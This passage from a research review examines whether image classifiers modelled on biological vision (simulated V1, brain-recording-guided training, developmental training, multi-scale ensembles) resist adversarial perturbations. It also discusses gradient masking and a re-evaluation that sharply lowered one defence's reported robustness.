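where the λs are the variances of the images along D perpendicular directions. If the images vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 20.

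They also estimate the dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours. The second-nearest neighbour is typically about 41% further away than the nearest in two dimensions, but only about 3.5% further in 20 dimensions. In high dimensions, the estimate is too low even with a million samples.

The table gives approximate participation ratios for one class. The figures for pure noise follow from the formula for a million pictures with random pixel values and are not from the study.

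| Images | 32×32×3 (3,072 values) | 224×224×3 (150,528 values) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | 10 | 20 |
| Samples from the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 250 | – |
| Samples from an ordinary network | 3,060 | Over 130,000 |
| Pure noise | 3,063 | 131,000 |

The neighbour measure also shows a large gap on CIFAR-10, with about 20 dimensions for photographs and at least 500 for the ordinary network. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They found a similar gap for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, even when the text was a string of random letters.

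Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets. Samples from nearly all the sets looked like noise to people, and only a few classes in the most robust networks produced recognisable pictures. These classes had some of the lowest ratios, such as 80 for deer in a network with 71% robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues predict that classifiers cannot become truly robust until this gap closes.

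To show how dimension could cause vulnerability, they model the set as an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. For CIFAR-10, this distance shrinks from about 22 when d is small to about 7 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions. High dimension alone is therefore not enough to explain adversarial perturbations. A distance of 7 is still four times the largest ℓ2 change, 1.7, that the benchmark's ℓ∞ 8/255 allows.

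The sampling method also weakens the case that dimension is the cause. An ordinary network needs only a tiny change to noise to classify it as a cat with high confidence, so the samples are still nearly pure noise and have nearly the same participation ratio. A more robust network needs larger changes, which leave less of the original noise. The correlation between dimension and robustness may therefore partly reflect the fact that some networks are harder to fool than others.

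The comparison with people also has a gap, because the figures of 10 and 20 describe only natural photographs of a class. People recognise cats in drawings and noisy photographs too. If people still see a cat after every sufficiently small change to a photograph, the set of images they call cats extends at least slightly in all 3,072 directions, so strictly it has as many dimensions as the space itself. Its participation ratio could still be low, because that ratio gives little weight to directions in which the set is thin, but nobody has measured it for human judgments.

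People don't see cats in static, so they do differ from ordinary networks, though by an unknown amount. It is less clear whether a classifier must close this gap to be robustly accurate. The benchmark never tests static, so a classifier could label a photograph correctly under every small change and still classify noise far from any photograph as a cat. However, Salvatore and colleagues found that when the set of images a network classified as "truck" lay far from noise, it also lay far from photographs of other things, which suggests that the two properties usually occur together in practice.

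### What the mismatch means for human sensitivity

The mismatch between the category boundaries of robust classifiers and people does not invalidate the effects experiments have found in people, but it matters for perturbations the network did not find.

A simple approximation shows how much a better model of human vision could help an attacker. Suppose that, for small changes to an image, the network's evidence for an answer rises fastest along one direction in image space and a person's rises fastest along another, with an angle θ between them. A perturbation along the network's direction then affects the person cos θ times as much as one of the same size along the person's own direction. An attacker with a perfect model of the person could therefore get the same effect with a perturbation cos θ times as large.

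In the 2023 experiment on nine animals, participants chose the attacker's target in about 10% of answers at an ℓ2 budget of 9. If cos θ were 0.5, a perfect model would need a budget of 4.5 to reach the same rate. Any value below about 0.68 would put that budget under 6.1, the ImageNet benchmark's maximum. Nobody has measured θ for people, and the approximation may fail for perturbations this large. The agreement rates above can't be used to estimate θ, because they come from images far from any photograph.

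Some direct evidence suggests that a better model of the viewer steers people more effectively. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* trained networks further on 246 people's answers to ambiguous handwritten digits. This made the networks about 20% more accurate at predicting the answers, and tuning a network to one person added about another 5%.

The researchers then tuned networks to 18 new participants and made digits intended to look like one number to one person and another number to their partner. Pairs split between the two intended numbers about 3% more often on these digits than on the original ones. When a pair split, each person gave the answer intended for them about 12% more often. The gains are modest, and the digits were ambiguous images rather than small perturbations of clear ones. The improvement was much larger in monkeys, where researchers could refit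 a model to the neurons.

Attacking several robust networks at once might also help, because so many of their faults are specific to one network. But agreement among networks doesn't guarantee that people will agree with them. Dujmović and colleagues found that people often rejected labels that at least nine of ten ordinary networks had agreed on.

The mismatch can also make people seem more vulnerable than they are. A tiny perturbation that changes the answer of a model of human vision may exploit a quirk of the model and have no effect on a person. A network's robust accuracy may therefore overestimate or underestimate human robust accuracy, so it cannot be used as a substitute. A perturbation found on a network is evidence about human vision only once it has been tested on people.

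## Classifiers built or trained to resemble biological vision

If a mechanism in biological vision makes it robust, a classifier that copies the mechanism well should have high robust accuracy. Researchers can test the classifier with white-box attacks, which they cannot run on a brain. High robust accuracy would strengthen the existence-proof argument, but low robust accuracy would be harder to interpret because the classifier might lack whatever protects biological vision.

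Adversarial training is the natural standard of comparison. It owes nothing to biology, and it has produced the best robust accuracy so far.

### A simulated primary visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) compared 30 networks with recordings from 102 neurons in monkey V1. Networks that better predicted the neurons' responses also tended to be more accurate under very weak white-box attacks, with a correlation of 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

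They then built the resemblance in, by replacing the first layers of a network with a fixed model of V1:

1. A bank of filters responds to edges of various orientations and widths. The researchers drew the filters' settings from published measurements of monkey neurons.
2. Half of the units imitate V1's simple cells, which respond only when an edge is in the right position. The other half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts in position.
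3. Each unit's output receives random noise with a variance equal to its average response, much like the variability of real neurons. The noise stays on during both training and use.

The researchers trained the remaining layers on ImageNet as usual, then attacked the whole system with PGD, averaging ten gradients at each step to reduce the effect of the noise. The ℓ∞ budgets ran from 1/1020 to 1/255, and the budgets in two other norms were similarly small. The system's average accuracy under these attacks was 51.1%, compared with 16.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50, but its accuracy on clean images was lower (71.7% compared with 75.6%).

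These budgets are far below the ImageNet benchmark's 4/255. A change of 1/1020 is a quarter of one brightness step. The accuracy of the network with the simulated V1 eventually fell to 0% as the budget increased.

An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 52.3% under the same attacks, about the same as the network with the simulated V1. The attacks lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, from only 62.4% on clean images, and lowered the other network's by more than 20. The network with the simulated V1 did better on ordinary image corruptions such as noise and blur, scoring 40.0% compared with 32.3% for the adversarially trained network.

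Most of the gain depended on the noise. Under attack, a version trained without it was 30.6 points less accurate than the version trained with it, and only about four points more accurate than the ordinary network. The two versions predicted the responses of V1 neurons almost equally well, so this measure of likeness to V1 does not explain the difference in robustness. A version with filter settings drawn evenly from the biological range was just as accurate under attack, so the gain did not depend on V1's particular mixture of settings.

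When Dapello and colleagues trained a network with noise and then switched the noise off for both the attack and the test, more than half of the gain in robustness remained. The noise had therefore done more than confuse the attacker, which can make a network look robust when it isn't. The later layers had apparently learned features that small changes disturb less. Noise was also more effective with the V1 filters than without them. Adding it to an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of the improvement that the filters and noise gave together.

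### Networks trained on brain recordings

In 2022 Dapello and several colleagues trained networks to match recordings from monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex, which is late in the visual pathway. The training loss penalized wrong labels, as usual, but also penalized responses in a late layer that didn't match those of the neurons. This method lets engineers copy what the cortex computes without knowing how its circuits do it.

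The IT sites that Guo and colleagues recorded were slightly more sensitive to small perturbations than the units of adversarially trained networks. Even a classifier whose units perfectly matched individual neurons might therefore be no more robust than an adversarially trained one.

Researchers have since applied the same idea to human brain scans. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to classify 50 ImageNet categories while matching fMRI responses from one of seven visual regions. They measured accuracy under PGD at ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 7/255, a range that includes the benchmark's 4/255. Networks trained to match later regions of the visual pathway were more robust than those trained to match earlier ones.

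The controls make this result more convincing than most. Some control networks had to match random signals, and others had to match real brain responses paired with the wrong pictures. Neither showed the same gain, so the benefit came from information in the brain's responses and not just from learning a second task.

Shao and colleagues wanted to know what that information was. One popular candidate is spatial frequency, which describes how finely light and dark alternate across a picture. Low frequencies carry coarse shapes and high frequencies carry fine detail. Earlier research had found that people recognise objects mainly from a narrow middle band, here 28 to 56 cycles per picture. Some researchers had attributed the robustness of brain-guided networks to a preference for low frequencies.

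To find out which frequencies a network relied on, they attacked it and measured the frequencies in the successful perturbations. Across ten networks, those that relied more on the human band were more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation between robustness and reliance on the lowest frequencies, below 3.5 cycles per picture, was 0.87.

They then trained new networks to prefer each band. A picture is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they scrambled the positions of all waves outside the chosen band, so that only this band still showed recognisable structure. The networks did come to rely more on the chosen band, but the effects on robustness were disappointing:

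- A preference for the human band made networks less robust, and a stronger preference made them worse still.
- A preference for low frequencies helped a little, although the shift in frequency was much larger than in the brain-guided networks.
- A preference for both the human band and the lowest frequencies left networks less robust than those with no special training.

The feature identified by a correlation of 0.98 therefore did harm when copied on its own. Shao and colleagues suggest that the preference for certain frequencies is a by-product of learning more brain-like representations, and that the protection may come from how these representations separate categories. Altering their networks' frequency preferences did not make the networks much more similar to the brain in other respects, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

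### Training that imitates infancy or human attention

Newborn babies see a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) compiled measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and altered the networks' training pictures to match. In the version they used for most tests, each pass through the training set represented two months of life. As the simulated age increased, blur decreased, colour strengthened and fainter patterns became visible. All test pictures were sharp and in full colour.

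Developmental training made networks rely much more on shape. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training on 1.5 million pictures chose the shape in 34% of the cases where it chose either. After developmental training the figure was 83%, compared with about 96% for adults. The growth of contrast sensitivity accounted for most of this change. Blur, which earlier studies had emphasised, contributed much less.

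Developmental training raised accuracy under PGD from 11% to 39% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.001, the largest tested. This limit is about a sixteenth of the ImageNet benchmark's and close to the smallest in the V1 study. Lu and colleagues also trained networks adversarially for comparison. These networks resisted white-box attacks well but did worse on random noise, with about half the accuracy of the developmentally trained network on the most severe impulse noise. Developmental training also took less than a quarter of the computing time of adversarial training.

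Stronger reliance on shape does not fully explain resistance to attack, because the adversarially trained networks relied on shape less than the developmentally trained ones. The study shows a simple way to make networks more human-like in several respects, but the method only slightly improves their resistance to adversarial perturbations.

Harmonization is a more direct way to make a network use the features that people use. During training, it penalises the network when the parts of a picture that most affect its answer differ from the parts that people find most useful. *Beyond Adversarial Robustness* (Feng, Linsley and colleagues, ICLR 2025 workshop) compared harmonization with adversarial training. It measured the smallest perturbation that changed each network's answer, and how much of that perturbation fell on the pixels that matter to people.

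As networks have become more accurate on ImageNet, they have tolerated larger perturbations, but the perturbations that fool them have matched the features humans use less closely. This is a version of the trade-off that Linsley and colleagues described in 2023. Harmonization and adversarial training both improved tolerance and the match with human features, but only harmonization did so without lowering ImageNet accuracy.

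A network can become more tolerant by this measure without its robust accuracy at a given budget improving. Suppose the smallest successful perturbation for every picture doubles from an ℓ2 size of 0.2 to 0.4. The network is then twice as tolerant, but its robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 3 is still zero. Feng and colleagues conclude only that such training can at least partly reduce the vulnerability.

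### A multi-scale ensemble and its re-evaluation

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) made the most ambitious recent claim for a biologically inspired defence, covering perturbations up to the full CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Human eyes make tiny involuntary movements even when a person looks steadily at one point, and they see less detail away from the centre of gaze, so the brain receives a stream of slightly different versions of a scene. The paper proposed that this variety helps make human vision robust.

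Their classifier receives four copies of each picture at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. Each copy has its own random noise, a shift of up to three pixels, and small changes in contrast and colour, so an attacker has to find a perturbation that works at several scales and positions.

The second part of the defence uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, its earlier layers still contain mostly dog-like features. They trained a small classifier on each of several layers and combined the answers by a rule called CrossMax:

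1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of its scores, so that no layer can dominate by producing larger numbers.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it, so that no class can win because of a single layer.
3. Take the third-highest remaining score for each class, and choose the class for which this is greatest.

Without adversarial training, they reported, the networks had a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255. A little adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%, better than any previous result on either collection. According to a post about the work, *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby*, the method took a hundredth to a thousandth as much computation as earlier methods.

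The perturbations also looked like the class they targeted. An attack that started from a blank image and targeted "cat" produced cat-like features. Adversarially trained networks have this property too, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesised that a network whose adversarial perturbations make sense to people will also be robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the classifier with the released code and built progressively stronger attacks. The table gives its accuracy on 100 test pictures from each collection, with the same budget of 8/255 throughout.

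| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
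| Best result of two such attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came when the attackers removed CrossMax from the copy of the classifier they attacked. The perturbations they found this way also fooled the complete classifier, so CrossMax had mostly made the classifier's errors harder for the attack to find instead of removing them.

The remaining 11% is more than would be expected of an ordinary network at this budget, so the ensemble may have a little real robustness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released the adversarially trained versions, so the new attacks did not test the 78% and 51% figures.

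The first version of the re-evaluation also had to be corrected, because a programming error had allowed perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget. Fort found the error, and Zhang and colleagues published new results. They now recommend saving the perturbed images and checking the size of the perturbations with a separate program.

The episode also weakens the link between recognisable perturbations and robustness, since this classifier produced them but was barely robust. Recognisable perturbations therefore can't replace testing a classifier with a strong attack.

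### Why gains shrink under better attacks

A defence can raise its robustness score either by moving a classifier's errors further from the original pictures or by making nearby errors harder to find. Only the first makes the classifier more robust. Researchers call the second gradient masking when it works by making gradients misleading.

Designs that imitate biology are prone to this because they often include noise, or operations that gradients do not pass through smoothly. Suppose the true gradient at some pixel value is 1 and noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 10. A single gradient then has the right sign only 54% of the time, so ℓ∞ PGD moves that value in the wrong direction almost as often as in the right one. Averaging 100 gradients reduces the standard deviation to 1 and gives the right sign 84% of the time, so the measured robust accuracy will fall even though the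 classifier has not changed.

Averaging does not help when an operation blocks or distorts the gradient every time. Attackers can instead replace the operation with a smoother one, compute the perturbation on this altered copy of the classifier, and test it on the original, as Zhang and colleagues did with CrossMax. Because each defence obscures its errors differently, a standard tool such as AutoAttack will miss some of them.

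A model of the retina shows the same effect. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a filter based on the electrical links between light-sensitive cells in front of several networks. The networks then kept 44% to 68% accuracy under PGD on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, but the protection disappeared when the attack's gradients were allowed to pass through the filter.

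The simulated V1 is a less clear case. Its designers did pass gradients through it and average over the noise, and part of the gain remained with the noise switched off. Stronger attacks might still lower its scores, but the available tests do not suggest that they would fall as far as the ensemble's did.

### Likeness to human vision across 144 networks

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 networks to test whether human-like networks are more robust in general, which studies of a single design can't show. They scored the networks on 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public library of tests of likeness to biological vision. Some benchmarks measure how well a network matches recordings from visual cortex, some how well it matches people's behaviour, and others how well it performs engineering tasks such as recognising distorted pictures. They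 then attacked each network with AutoAttack at three small ℓ∞ budgets.

The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy the average score in each group explained.

| Average score | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to recordings from visual cortex | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Match to people's behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Performance on engineering tasks | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

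The relation was weak at the smallest perturbation budget and almost absent at the largest, 1/255, where none of the three correlations was statistically significant. Even the largest budget was only a quarter of the ImageNet benchmark's. The correlation of 0.85 in the V1 study would correspond to 72% of the variation, but that study used fewer networks and only one kind of V1 recording.

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better. At the smallest budgets, the neural benchmarks that best predicted it compared networks with two later visual areas, V4 and IT. At 1/255, the best of them measured responses to natural textures in V2, the area after V1. Among the engineering tasks, the best predictors at that budget measured whether a network classified objects by shape when shape and texture conflicted. Scores on many of the behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robust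 accuracy at the two larger budgets.

Hoak and colleagues call the best benchmarks strong predictors, but judging by the scale of their chart, the correlations reach only about 0.4. They calculated 315 correlations across 144 networks, and chance alone would make the largest about 0.25. The largest correlations they found are therefore probably real, but the smaller ones need confirmation on other networks.

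It is also unclear whether resembling human vision makes networks robust. The robust networks had similar scores across the benchmarks, which Hoak and colleagues take as a sign that particular kinds of likeness lead to robustness. But the sample included adversarially trained networks, which may have scored alike only because they share a training method. Adversarial training may make networks both more robust and more sensitive to shape. In that case, training a network to score well on a shape benchmark might add little robustness, much as training for the human frequency band did not help.

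Hoak and colleagues also left the most direct attempts to copy the brain, seven networks with a simulated V1, out of the comparison because AutoAttack could not run on them properly. They suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated the robustness of these networks, but the failed runs don't measure how robust the networks are.

### A missing mechanism or no strong mechanism

No biologically inspired classifier, when tested against attacks tailored to it, has yet matched the best adversarially trained networks at the perturbation sizes used in benchmarks. This may be because nobody has copied the right mechanism. The existing copies are crude. The simulated V1 models only one early stage of visual processing, without feedback from later stages, and developmental training imitates only three aspects of infant vision.

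Another weakness of training on recordings is that a network can match neurons closely on ordinary photographs and still rely on faint patterns that the neurons ignore, as in the regression example from Wang, Prince and colleagues. So even if the brain is robust, this training might pass on little of its robustness. Recordings of responses to perturbed pictures would correct some of these errors, because they would show which small changes the neurons ignore.

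The brain-guided networks are the best evidence that classifiers could still gain robustness by copying biological vision. Their robustness depended on real brain responses matched to the correct pictures, and it increased as the guidance came from later visual regions.

Alternatively, biology may have no strong protection against perturbations of this size. The sensitivity of IT neurons and the CIFAR-10 pictures that people misread at 8/255 both suggest this, as does a detailed model of the fly's visual system. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that a network based on the fly's actual wiring was easy to fool about approaching objects, and that similar networks without the detailed wiring were more robust in almost every test. The textures that fooled the network reversed the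 same motion signal as an illusion that deceives real flies, so the network may have reproduced a biological weakness.

People might also seem robust partly because attackers don't know the details of their brains and eye movements. A classifier that copied the brain's noise and the eyes' movements would not gain this protection, because a white-box attacker can average over the noise and simulate the movements.

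The evidence suggests that imitating biological noise, filtering and eye movements gives classifiers little protection at benchmark budgets. At those budgets, the protection mostly disappeared once attackers accounted for it, and the gains that survived were at much smaller budgets. It is still unclear whether imitating the later visual cortex helps. A fair test would attack brain-guided networks at 4/255 with methods tailored to them and compare them with adversarially trained networks of the same size. If better recordings kept raising the brain-guided networks' robust accuracy, that would be good reason to think the cortex has a mechanism worth copying.
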